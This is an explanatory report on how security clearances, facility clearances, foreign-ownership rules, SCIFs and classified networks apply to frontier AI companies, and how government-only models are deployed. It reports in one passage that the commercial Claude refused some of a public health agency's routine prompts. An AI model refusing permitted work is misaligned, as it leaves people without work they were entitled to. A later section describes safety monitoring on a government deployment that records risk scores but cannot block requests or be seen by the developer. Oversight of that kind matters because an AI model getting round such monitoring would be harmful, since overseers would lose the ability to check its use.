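# Security clearances and classified work inside frontier AI companies

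## What are a security clearance, a cleared company and a classified network?

Classified information is information that the United States government has formally decided to protect against disclosure, under either a presidential order (currently Executive Order 13526) or the Atomic Energy Act. Private companies do much of the work that uses it. Makers of aircraft, satellites and weapons have worked under its rules for decades, but most of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models began doing so recently. Since 2024 the leading American ones, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, have to differing degrees hired people with security clearances, sought approved secure rooms, supplied models for classified government networks and appointed former intelligence officials to boards and advisory councils. These arrangements affect who may work on which systems,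 what researchers may tell one another and what the companies may say in public.

Before classified work can begin, the government must clear the person, clear the company that employs them, and approve the room and computer system where the work happens. Each approval has its own rules, and none can replace another. For example, a researcher who kept a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job may not open a Secret file at an AI company that has no clearance of its own. Even a cleared company may not keep such a file in an ordinary office.

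Managing the approvals is a full-time job. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job posting for San Francisco or Washington, describes a role tracking employees' clearances, nominating them for particular programs, arranging their visits to government sites and preparing their requests for accounts on government networks. Applicants must already hold Top Secret eligibility.

### The person

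Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification by the harm that officials expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see information up to one of those levels. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), the federal rules for contractors that hold classified information, also requires that an employee have a "need to know", meaning that their current task requires the particular information. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, which still applies after they leave the job. The full text of these rules is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

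People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to request it, and may do so only when access is essential to a classified contract. The NISPOM requires contractors to keep requests to the minimum and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees" for future use. A company can start the process for someone it has not yet hired, but only once the candidate has accepted a written offer in writing, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance being granted.

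The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, on matters such as past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. A simpler form began replacing it in 2026. The company's security officer may use the answers only to check that the form is complete. Investigators run automated record checks and hold interviews where needed. Confidential and Secret clearances require the same level of investigation, while Top Secret requires a more extensive one.

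Adjudicators, the officials who decide the case, apply a single set of criteria across the government: the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence.) SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct;
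- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs the whole record, good and bad, including how old and how serious any misconduct was. This leaves a good deal to judgment. Concerns under a single guideline can still be enough for a refusal, and the directive requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", so an unclear record can count against the applicant.

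The guideline on foreign influence probably matters most for AI companies because their staff is international. It covers relatives, friends and business associates abroad, shared living quarters and substantial foreign investments. These ties count against an applicant when they create a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, and the adjudicator considers which country is involved. An applicant can address the concern by showing, for example, that their loyalties in the United States are so deep and long-standing that they would resolve any conflict in its favor. Dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify a US citizen. ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017) identified only one major change between the 2005 guidelines and the current ones, in the guideline on foreign preference.

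Some information requires more than a clearance. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that the intelligence agencies divide into separate compartments. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give someone access to SCI; the authority responsible for the material decides who gets it. For SCI eligibility, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2008) applies its own personnel standards in addition to SEAD 4. Special access programs, which place extra controls on particular projects, also decide who gets access to them.

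No general rule requires every applicant to take a polygraph, but an agency may require one if its policies allow the test. In its posting, OpenAI asks for someone who can pass any polygraph a customer requires. SEAD 4 bars officials from acting against a person solely on an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts, without other significant information.

Security clearances used to be reviewed every several years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most background investigations, stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them, using automated checks to flag new information about cleared people as it appears. About 984,000 of the people enrolled with DCSA,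 roughly a quarter of the total, work in industry, according to the trade news site ClearanceJobs. Contractors complained to the agency that an unresolved alert can block an employee's move to a new program and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

A cleared company must also report adverse information about its cleared employees, though not rumor, and suspicious approaches by outsiders to the government. It must report adverse information about an employee even if it has dismissed them. The company may be protected from liability for defamation over reports that the rules require.

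#### How long it takes

In the latest figures that ClearanceJobs reported, a first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took an average of 243 days, made up of 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A first Secret clearance averaged 197 days, including 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication. At both levels, the investigation took less than half of the total time.

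These numbers are not directly comparable with earlier ones. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025, but only for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The newer averages include the slowest 10 percent, so the two sets can't be used to measure how much the wait has grown.

Government-wide figures are lower than those for contractors. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council put the whole process at 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 85 days for the tier that includes Secret, against targets of 75 and 40. These figures cover the fastest 90 percent of cases. The averages include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) pointed out, so the contractor figures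 are a better guide for an AI company planning a hire. The official figures also change between reports. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for that quarter showed Top Secret investigations down to 57 days by the quarter's end, but the next report gave 90 days for the same quarter.

*AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports DCSA's optimism about automation, but average end-to-end times for contractors are nowhere near that fast. The one recognized shortcut is temporary eligibility, which DCSA may grant while the investigation continues if nothing adverse has turned up. It normally lasts no more than a year, and DCSA may withdraw it without the employee being able to appeal.

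Intelligence agencies run their own clearance process for people they hire directly. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says it takes nine to twelve months on average and that an existing clearance may not speed it up.

#### People who are not citizens

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. A green card, seniority or long service at the company doesn't change this. Contractors' non-citizen employees can see classified information only under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which is not a clearance and covers specified information for one contract.

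The NISPOM reserves the LAA for "rare circumstances". The person must have unique or unusual skills that the contract urgently needs, there must be no cleared or clearable citizen readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve. An LAA does not cover information above Secret. It also does not cover intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, communications security material (such as encryption systems), or anything that a US disclosure official has not found releasable to the person's country. Most information from other governments is excluded too, with a narrow exception for citizens of NATO countries who work on NATO contracts.

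Authorizing a non-citizen requires more paperwork than a citizen's Secret clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the company must first obtain a written disclosure decision or an export license approved by the State Department, and it must have an approved plan for controlling what the person can access. The person then undergoes the investigation used for Top Secret, but can get access no higher than Secret and cannot get temporary access while waiting. According to DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations*, the authorization ends when the program does, and moving to another contractor requires a new letter of justification.

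LAA holders face daily restrictions at work even after approval. Under a defense inspection checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-245764* (2026), inspectors confirm that LAA holders cannot move freely through areas where people store or discuss classified information, and that a cleared US citizen keeps continuous control of the material. An LAA holder's computer account may access only the data named in the authorization.

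### The company

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees may see classified information on its behalf. Despite its name, this clearance, formally an "entity eligibility determination", is mainly a decision about the organization rather than its buildings. A company, like a person, cannot apply for its own clearance. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires sponsorship by a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the company must need the access for a legitimate government purpose. A company can be sponsored while it is still bidding for a contract. It must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. A cleared company may advertise jobs that require clearances, but it may not use its own clearance as advertising.

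The people in three company posts must always hold clearances. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and cannot delegate this responsibility. The facility security officer runs day-to-day protection, and the insider threat official looks for signs that someone inside might misuse access. One person may hold more than one of these posts. Under eCFR's *Procedures*, the company must also list every other official or major owner who can influence its management or its classified contracts. The supervising agency then either requires those people to hold clearances or lets the board exclude them. For most contracts of the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025), that agency is DCSA.

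To exclude a director or officer, the board must pass a formal resolution certifying that the person "will not require, will not have" classified access and holds no position from which to harm the company's classified work. An AI company can therefore keep a foreign or uncleared director, but that director helps govern a company whose classified work is hidden from them, and has to rely on cleared colleagues for assurance that this work is in order.

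#### Foreign owners

Foreign money raises a separate problem. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in the company in a way that could expose classified information or damage performance of a classified contract. A company under FOCI cannot get a facility clearance until it has put measures in place that satisfy the supervising agency. What those measures are depends mainly on how much power the foreign owner has:

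| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it will have no classified access, and renews the certification yearly |
| A right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
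| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but no majority; access to the most sensitive categories usually needs a further government finding |
| Effective control, with the owner's votes handed over | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares, and the company's eligibility carries no extra restrictions |

Influence can also come through loans or foreign revenue, and the remedy might then be to end a contract, diversify income or separate the cleared unit from the rest of the company. All the agreements in the last three rows of the table require a permanent security committee of the board and a technology control plan. The plan sets out how measures such as badges, escorts and segregated work areas will keep non-citizen employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see.

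#### The contract form

A facility clearance sets the highest level of classified information a company may access, while each contract determines what it may see within that limit. For each classified contract, the government attaches DD Form 254, the Contract Security Classification Specification. The General Services Administration's acquisition manual, in *Processing security requirements checklist (DD Form 254)*, makes the contracting officer responsible for preparing the form and identifying the areas of classified information involved. The form opens with the facility clearance the work requires. Under the Department of Defense's *A Guide for the Preparation of a DD Form 254* (2011), that box takes only Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, not special categories such as SCI. If a project later needs more sensitive data, the specification has to change before the company can see it,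 even if the company's existing clearance is high enough.

### The place and the network

A cleared company needs separate approval, beyond its facility clearance, to store classified material. Many contractors do without this approval by sending staff to work at government sites, where the host's security rules apply.

The requirement is stricter for SCI, which needs a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"). A SCIF is a room, suite or building constructed to resist intrusion and eavesdropping. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a SCIF that an intelligence agency has already accredited. The agency's head, or an official the head has chosen, grants the accreditation. A different official must decide on any waiver of the building standards, so that the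 person who wants a room approved can't also excuse its defects. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's SCIFs when these meet the standards without a waiver.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), but Secret and even Top Secret information do not necessarily, according to a military building standard that EverySpec reproduces. An AI company could therefore do a good deal of Secret work without building a SCIF, although news coverage often treats SCIFs as the general mark of classified work.

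Computer networks are separated in the same way. The Department of War runs NIPRNet for unclassified data, SIPRNet for data up to Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret material and SCI. OpenAI's posting mentions requests for NIPRNet and SIPRNet accounts. SIPRNet and JWICS do not connect to the public internet the way an office network does, and moving a file from a higher network to a lower one requires a controlled transfer and a check that nothing classified goes with it. A contractor that processes classified data on its own premises must appoint a security manager for that system who is cleared to at least the level of the data on it.

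For an AI model, this means the company has to install a copy inside the classified environment. Even an engineer who debugs the public version every day cannot log in to that copy without the right clearance, a need to know and an account.

### One contract, two researchers

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn AI, wins a contract to adapt its language model so that military planners can ask it about supply records classified Secret. Tarn has never done classified work. It wants two of the researchers who helped train the model to work on the project. Maria is a US citizen, and Jonas is a German citizen with a green card.

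Before the bid, Maria, Jonas and Tarn can do nothing to get a clearance. When the contracting office decides that bidders will need to see classified requirements, it sponsors Tarn for a Secret facility clearance. Tarn declares its foreign investors, puts forward its three security officials for investigation, and passes resolutions excluding two directors who will not seek clearances. It can name Maria for processing at the same time. Her case does not delay Tarn's, because she is not one of the required officials, but she may not see classified information until both clearances are granted. Until then, she and Jonas do the same work, on the public model and on made-up supply records.

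Maria's case begins on March 1. If it takes the contractor average of 197 days, she gets her answer in mid-September, though temporary eligibility could let her start sooner if Tarn's own clearance is in place. She signs the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness and receives a SIPRNet account. Tarn still has no approved storage, so she works in a government building. She may read the supply records her task requires, but her clearance doesn't entitle her to browse other Secret material on the network, even if it might be useful for the model.

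Jonas can't join the classified work unless Tarn can justify an LAA. Tarn would have to argue that his skills are unusual, that the contract urgently needs them and that no suitable citizen is readily available, which is awkward to claim with Maria already on the project. Officials would also have to decide that the supply records can be released to Germany. If they agreed, he would face a more extensive investigation than Maria did and have no temporary access while he waited. Once approved, he could work only on those records, under the control of a cleared citizen.

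Tarn may well decide that the application is not worth it. In that case Jonas can still improve the unclassified base model and write the training code that Maria carries across to the classified side, but he cannot get a full account of how the model performs there. If the adapted model gives wrong answers about a shipment whose details are Secret, Maria may tell him only what she can put in unclassified terms. She might reproduce the fault with invented data and send him that.

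A year later the customer wants to add intelligence reports that are Top Secret and SCI. Almost every approval must now be at a higher level. Tarn needs a Top Secret facility clearance and a revised DD 254. Maria needs the more extensive investigation, a separate decision on SCI and perhaps a polygraph, and she must do the new part of the work in an accredited SCIF, on a network approved for it. An LAA would not help Jonas, because it excludes both Top Secret and intelligence information. If he became a US citizen, Tarn could sponsor him for an ordinary clearance, and the adjudicator would then weigh his family and property in Germany under the guideline on foreign influence.

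When the contract ends, Tarn withdraws Maria's access because she no longer needs it, but she is still bound by her promise of secrecy. She can regain access for later work without a new investigation if her eligibility and her last investigation are still current. An LAA would lapse. The government may end Tarn's facility clearance if the company has no other classified work.

### Classified, proprietary and export-controlled information

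Most of what Maria and Jonas know about Tarn's model was never classified. The model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and training methods are trade secrets, which means they have commercial value because competitors lack them, and the company takes reasonable steps to protect them. Tarn decides who sees them, so it can give Jonas the weights and refuse them to Maria, or to a general with a Top Secret clearance. If someone leaks them, Tarn can sue, and theft of trade secrets can be a crime, but the leak doesn't break any classification rule. A company's own background checks, locked server rooms and limits on internal access can be as strict as a government program's, but they don't make anything classified.

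Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. That is why the supply records are Secret and Tarn's base model is not. The adapted model is a harder case because a language model can reproduce parts of its training data. Officials would probably have to treat a version trained on Secret records as Secret, though the training method could remain Tarn's trade secret. The same weights can therefore be subject to both trade secret and classification rules, with the company controlling the commercial rights and the government controlling who may see them.

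Export controls are a separate set of laws that restrict the release of certain technology to foreign countries and foreign persons. They apply to plenty of technology that is neither classified nor secret to the company's staff. Permanent residents, like citizens and protected persons such as refugees, are not foreign persons under these laws, so Tarn can show Jonas export-controlled technology without a license, although it cannot show him a Secret document. Giving controlled technology to a colleague on a temporary work visa, even in Tarn's California office, can count as a "deemed export". An export license would not clear the colleague to see the supply records, and DCSA states that an LAA "cannot serve as an export authorization".

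## How did AI companies build up cleared staff and secure facilities?

AI companies rarely disclose how many of their staff hold clearances or where their secure rooms are, and the rule against using a facility clearance as advertising gives them another reason not to. Most of the public evidence comes from job postings, because the companies have to describe jobs to potential applicants.

A job advertisement shows what a company intended at the time, but not whether anyone took the job, the company kept to the plan or the government gave its approval. Court documents provide some of the missing evidence for Anthropic, but the evidence for OpenAI comes mainly from its own postings.

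### Anthropic

Around late November 2024, Anthropic advertised for a facility security officer, one of the three posts that every cleared company must fill with a cleared person. *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* tied the job to Anthropic's work with government agencies on testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Applicants needed at least ten years in the field and a current Top Secret clearance with SCI access. The duties included supporting the design of SCIFs and alarm systems, authorizing couriers and managing communications security, which means accounting for encryption equipment and keys. Anthropic probably meant to hold classified material on its premises, since a company whose staff do all their classified work at government sites has little need for its own couriers or encryption keys.

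Anthropic's advertisement for a *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* survives in reposts that disagree on salary. One copy lists $340,000 to $400,000 a year, and another lists $220,000 to $340,000. The advertisement's date is an estimate based on a job board's "24 days ago" label on a copy stored on December 22.

Anthropic soon sought someone more senior. Its early 2025 job posting, *Head of Public Sector Security*, called for at least 15 years' experience and involved building a team and guiding the company through the facility clearance process. The wording suggests that Anthropic did not yet have its clearance.

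DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court gave no date for the decision but placed it before February 27, 2026, so the vetting must have started by the end of August 2024, about three months before the advertisement for a security officer. If the clearance was still pending in early 2025, the vetting began no earlier than mid-2023. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in which the company says it began working toward government approvals in 2023. The vetting took more than twice as long as the average wait for an individual contractor's Top Secret clearance.

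Anthropic may have done some classified work before it received its clearance. According to the complaint, it worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. It could have done so without a clearance if government staff ran the tests on government systems.

In late February and early March 2026, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. DCSA is part of the same department, but Anthropic stated on March 9 that its facility clearance and "numerous" staff clearances remained in place. A court ruled the designation unlawful in August. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that a second case, about a separate designation, was still ongoing in November.

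Anthropic was still hiring for classified work in August 2026. Its *Personnel Security Management Specialist* job posting described an industrial security team responsible for the company's facility clearances, classified contracts and employee clearances. The contracts came from defense and intelligence agencies and covered both sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and "collateral" information, which is classified material outside SCI and special access programs.

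The specialist's daily work would be to add people to contracts, remove them, train them and collect their reports of foreign travel and contacts. Cleared employees must file these reports for as long as they hold their clearances, which is a burden at a company with colleagues and conferences all over the world. Anthropic wanted the new hire to automate the paperwork with Claude, its own model, but warned that government constraints would keep much of it manual.

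Anthropic's team was tiny. The company told applicants they would be the "second hire" since the program began. About a year and a half earlier, it had advertised for a head to build a team covering physical security, personnel security and classified programs. Anthropic either hired far fewer people than it had planned or put them elsewhere in the company.

Anthropic's cleared staff also include people who don't administer clearances. The company sought a National Security Policy Lead who held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access or had held one in the previous two years. Some of its technical staff hold clearances as well. The news site AIChief reported a sworn declaration by Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that cleared employees had built the models meant for classified use. He added that to his knowledge no other AI company had done this. He is in a better position to know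 about Anthropic than about its rivals, and he made the statement on behalf of one side in a lawsuit.

Another posting, Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector*, is for someone to seek authorizations for computer systems up to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud standard for information classified Secret. The specialist would also handle the intelligence agencies' requirements. Anthropic considered a clearance an advantage but did not require one, presumably because much of the work is unclassified engineering and documentation.

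### OpenAI

OpenAI's postings describe a program with more specialized jobs, spread over several cities. On August 1, 2025, an investor's job board listed OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025), a job covering San Francisco, Washington and New York. The person hired would direct the design, accreditation and running of "multiple SCIFs" and ensure they met TEMPEST standards, which limit the stray electronic signals an eavesdropper could pick up from equipment. The passage on SCIFs was a statement of intent qualified by "as needed", so it did not commit OpenAI to a particular number.

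In 2026 OpenAI advertised two jobs, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* and *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* in San Francisco, for people who help build and run secure facilities. Both jobs also involve work on Fixed Facility Checklists, which describe a room's construction and defenses for the official who decides whether to accredit it.

The initials in those titles stand for two roles that a government customer assigns to someone at the company. A contractor special security officer (CSSO) oversees security for SCI, and a contractor program security officer (CPSO) usually does so for special access programs. A more senior post, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, covers both. The manager would bring people into programs, handle inspections and incidents, and close programs down when they end. Special access programs may also need their own accredited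 rooms. A company has little reason to hire such a manager unless it has special access work or expects it soon.

All these postings, and the one for a personnel security specialist, are for people who already hold high clearances:

| OpenAI post | Clearance | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| Head of industrial security (2025) | Active Top Secret with SCI | Full-scope test strongly preferred |
| Secure facilities, Washington (2026) | Active Top Secret with SCI | Full-scope test |
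| Secure facilities, San Francisco (2026) | Active Top Secret with SCI | None stated |
| Special programs manager (2026) | Active Top Secret eligibility and current SCI access | Counterintelligence test before applying; full-scope test if a customer requires it |
| Personnel security specialist (2026) | Active Top Secret eligibility and current SCI access | Any test a customer requires |

A counterintelligence polygraph covers topics such as espionage, sabotage and secret foreign contacts. A full-scope polygraph adds questions about personal conduct, including crime and drug use, and is common at agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency. OpenAI therefore probably serves intelligence agencies or expects to, and the difference between its two facilities posts suggests that more of that work happens in Washington. This is weak evidence, since an employer can ask for more than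 its current contracts require.

These requirements also limit where OpenAI can recruit. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so nearly everyone who qualifies must come from the government or another contractor. But OpenAI's security staff can then start work without waiting many months for a new clearance.

The personnel security specialist handles visit requests, which implies that cleared employees attend classified meetings at other organizations' sites, where the host has to confirm each visitor's clearance and reason for coming. The specialist also handles briefings and debriefings, which mark the start and end of a person's access to a program. OpenAI describes a "high-volume" queue of cases and wants better procedures to reduce the backlog, so it appears to have been handling many requests when it wrote the posting.

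OpenAI almost certainly has a facility clearance, because its employees could not see classified information on its behalf without one. The postings don't give the clearance's level or date, or identify any accredited SCIF. But the special programs manager's duties include operating and modifying SCIFs as well as establishing them, which suggests that OpenAI had at least one or expected to have one soon.

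### xAI, Google and Meta

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements similar to Anthropic's in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's complaint. Such an agreement doesn't prove that a company has a facility clearance, because a defense agency can also buy unclassified work. Meta was not among the four companies, but it may have cleared staff for other purposes.

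Pentagon officials said in early 2026 that they had cleared xAI's and OpenAI's models for use in classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). This doesn't prove that xAI has a facility clearance or a SCIF, because the approval was for a product on a government network, where the government itself or a cleared contractor could install it.

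xAI does now have a parent with long experience of national security work. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions in the launch program run by the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that operates American spy satellites. It could presumably lend xAI experienced security officers, and perhaps rooms. But DCSA clears legal entities one at a time, so a clearance for SpaceX would not automatically cover a subsidiary.

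A job posting at Google or Meta that requires a clearance would, by itself, be weak evidence that the company is hiring cleared staff for frontier AI. Both companies have many other products, and Google sells cloud services to government agencies, so a cleared engineer there might never work on a frontier model. A posting would be more useful evidence if it connected the clearance to the team that trains or adapts the models.

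### How many people and how many rooms?

The public record gives no total for cleared staff or secure facilities at AI companies. The closest it comes to a staff count is Anthropic's complaint, which uses the word "numerous." The size of a security team is a poor guide to the number of cleared staff, because one officer can administer clearances for many people. Any count would also depend on whether "cleared" includes people who kept their eligibility from an earlier job but do no classified work in their current one.

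Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies. This hiring also doesn't show that the companies have cleared staff, because protecting a company's own trade secrets does not require a clearance.

Secure rooms are just as hard to count. A job posting that mentions SCIFs may not mean the company plans to build one. Anthropic listed experience with SCIF standards, alongside data center security, as a plus for a physical security project job, but the same skills are useful for guarding an ordinary office. A company can also use a secure room that belongs to a partner or a government agency.

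Having a model on a classified network does not prove that an AI company has a SCIF. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified networks. But the Department of War used Anthropic's government-only models through partners' platforms, so the partners or the government may have supplied the rooms and servers.

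### Foreign investors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) cannot grant a facility clearance to a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) until protective measures are in place. Its decision to clear Anthropic therefore means that it either found no FOCI or accepted protective measures. The court order and the complaint don't show which.

Companies declare their foreign interests to the government on Standard Form 328, including foreign shareholdings of 5 percent or more and foreign directors, loans and income. They don't normally publish their answers, so outsiders have to rely on stock market filings and press reports, which are written for other purposes.

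Gulf sovereign wealth funds have bought shares in several frontier AI companies. These investments don't bar the companies from classified work. If an Abu Dhabi fund owned 3 percent of a company and had no right to a board seat, DCSA would usually ask for a board resolution, if it wanted any remedy at all. If the fund could appoint a director, the company would normally need a security control agreement.

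Under the NISPOM, officials weigh the size of the stake, whether a foreign government owns the investor, what record of espionage against the United States the investor's country has, and how sensitive the classified work is. DCSA might therefore treat a 3 percent stake held by a state fund more strictly than the same stake held by a private Canadian pension fund.

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is easier to manage when founders keep control, at least if they are US citizens, because outside shareholders then have little power to direct the company. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, Elon Musk would have enough votes after the offering to decide any matter put to shareholders, including who sits on the board. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that founder control is also prominent in Anthropic's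 filing to go public, and that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Leases on that scale could matter for FOCI if a large part were owed to foreign-controlled companies, because influence can come through debts and contracts as well as shares. The total does not show who the counterparties are.

Even small foreign holdings can cause alarm. In February 2026 Senators Warren and Kim wrote to the Pentagon about reports that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX stock directly and appeared on its list of main shareholders. At the senators' valuation of around $800 billion, a $1 billion investment buys about an eighth of one percent of the company, far below the 5 percent in the government's form and too little to give control. The senators worried that investors from a rival state might gain technology or leverage by other means, such as access to information.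 Because SpaceX absorbed xAI that month, the same shareholders also matter to any FOCI review of xAI.

A stock market listing makes ownership harder to track, because shares trade daily and are often held in a broker's name. A cleared company must still report material changes to what it told the government about its foreign interests, and DCSA can then ask for new measures or suspend the clearance.

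## How do government-only models differ from public ones?

A government-only model usually starts from the same technology as the public product. It differs in which requests it refuses, who can see how people use it, and what the customer has agreed not to do with it. Two of these arrangements are publicly documented in detail, Anthropic's because the company sued the government and OpenAI's because the company published part of its contract.

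### Deployments since 2024

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* dates the company's work on classified networks to June 2024. That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Analysts could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers approved for information up to Secret. Palantir already had the approvals and many defense and intelligence customers, so Anthropic could reach classified users while it was probably still waiting for its own facility clearance.

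OpenAI started with the national laboratories, agreeing in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three laboratories work on nuclear weapons. Here the customer owns the machine that runs the model.

Claude Gov is a set of Anthropic models built for national security customers. The Department of War has used it since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic announced the models that June. In August it agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to offer them to all three branches of government, so not every Claude Gov user does classified work.

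Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, one of four worth up to $200 million each, had a two-year term. OpenAI's agreement was probably for unclassified work. The company later wrote that it had held back from classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a further deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Those talks led to the dispute described below. OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment in February 2026 and amended the terms on March 2. In May the department reached agreements with several companies. These presumably allow "any lawful use", because Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services do so.

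### Refusals, filters and logs

Companies train public models to refuse some requests that are routine in government. When it announced Claude Gov, Anthropic said the models refuse less often when they work with classified material. It also said they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages important to national security.

A 2025 case shows why an agency might want a government-only model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Government lawyers later brought up the episode in court, but Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled it.

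Refusals come from the model's training. Companies also surround the model with a "safety stack" of filters, monitoring and classifiers (smaller programs that flag suspicious requests). On the public version of Claude, this stack can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it. On Claude Gov, the stack only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

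Anthropic also can't access, change or shut down a Claude Gov model after delivering it, and the deployed copy doesn't learn from use. Updating it requires training a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. Most of these details come from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut them.

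The remaining protection is the usage policy. By January 2026, the department's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce either ban or directly see what the department did with the model. It could have learned of a violation by an official only from the customer or a leak.

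OpenAI chose a different design, at least on paper:

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov at the Department of War | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful requests | Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene | Monitoring records risk scores but cannot intervene | OpenAI says it runs and updates its own safety stack |
| What the company can see | Activity that its safeguards flag | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI; it does not say which logs |
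| Where the model runs | Commercial cloud | Partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Limits on use | Full usage policy | Fewer limits, with two firm bans | All lawful purposes, with listed limits |

"Cloud only" means OpenAI does not supply the model for edge devices, which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone or vehicle. A model on an edge device can keep working without a connection and would be much harder for its maker to monitor.

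OpenAI has argued that other companies reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings support that claim as it applies to the monitoring of Claude Gov, but they don't show that Anthropic removed the model's safety training.

### Training on classified data

A model can work with classified documents without any training on them. An analyst can paste a report into a prompt, or software can search a database the analyst has permission to see, then pass the relevant text to the model. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model retains none of the text after the session, although the network's logs might keep it.

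Training a model on classified data changes its weights, and the model may later repeat parts of that data, which is a problem for the need-to-know rule. If an agency trained one model on ten compartments of intelligence, it could not rely on the model to withhold nine of them from a user with access to only one. The agency would have to restrict the model to people with access to all ten, or train separate models. A search system is easier to control because it can check each user's permissions before it retrieves a document.

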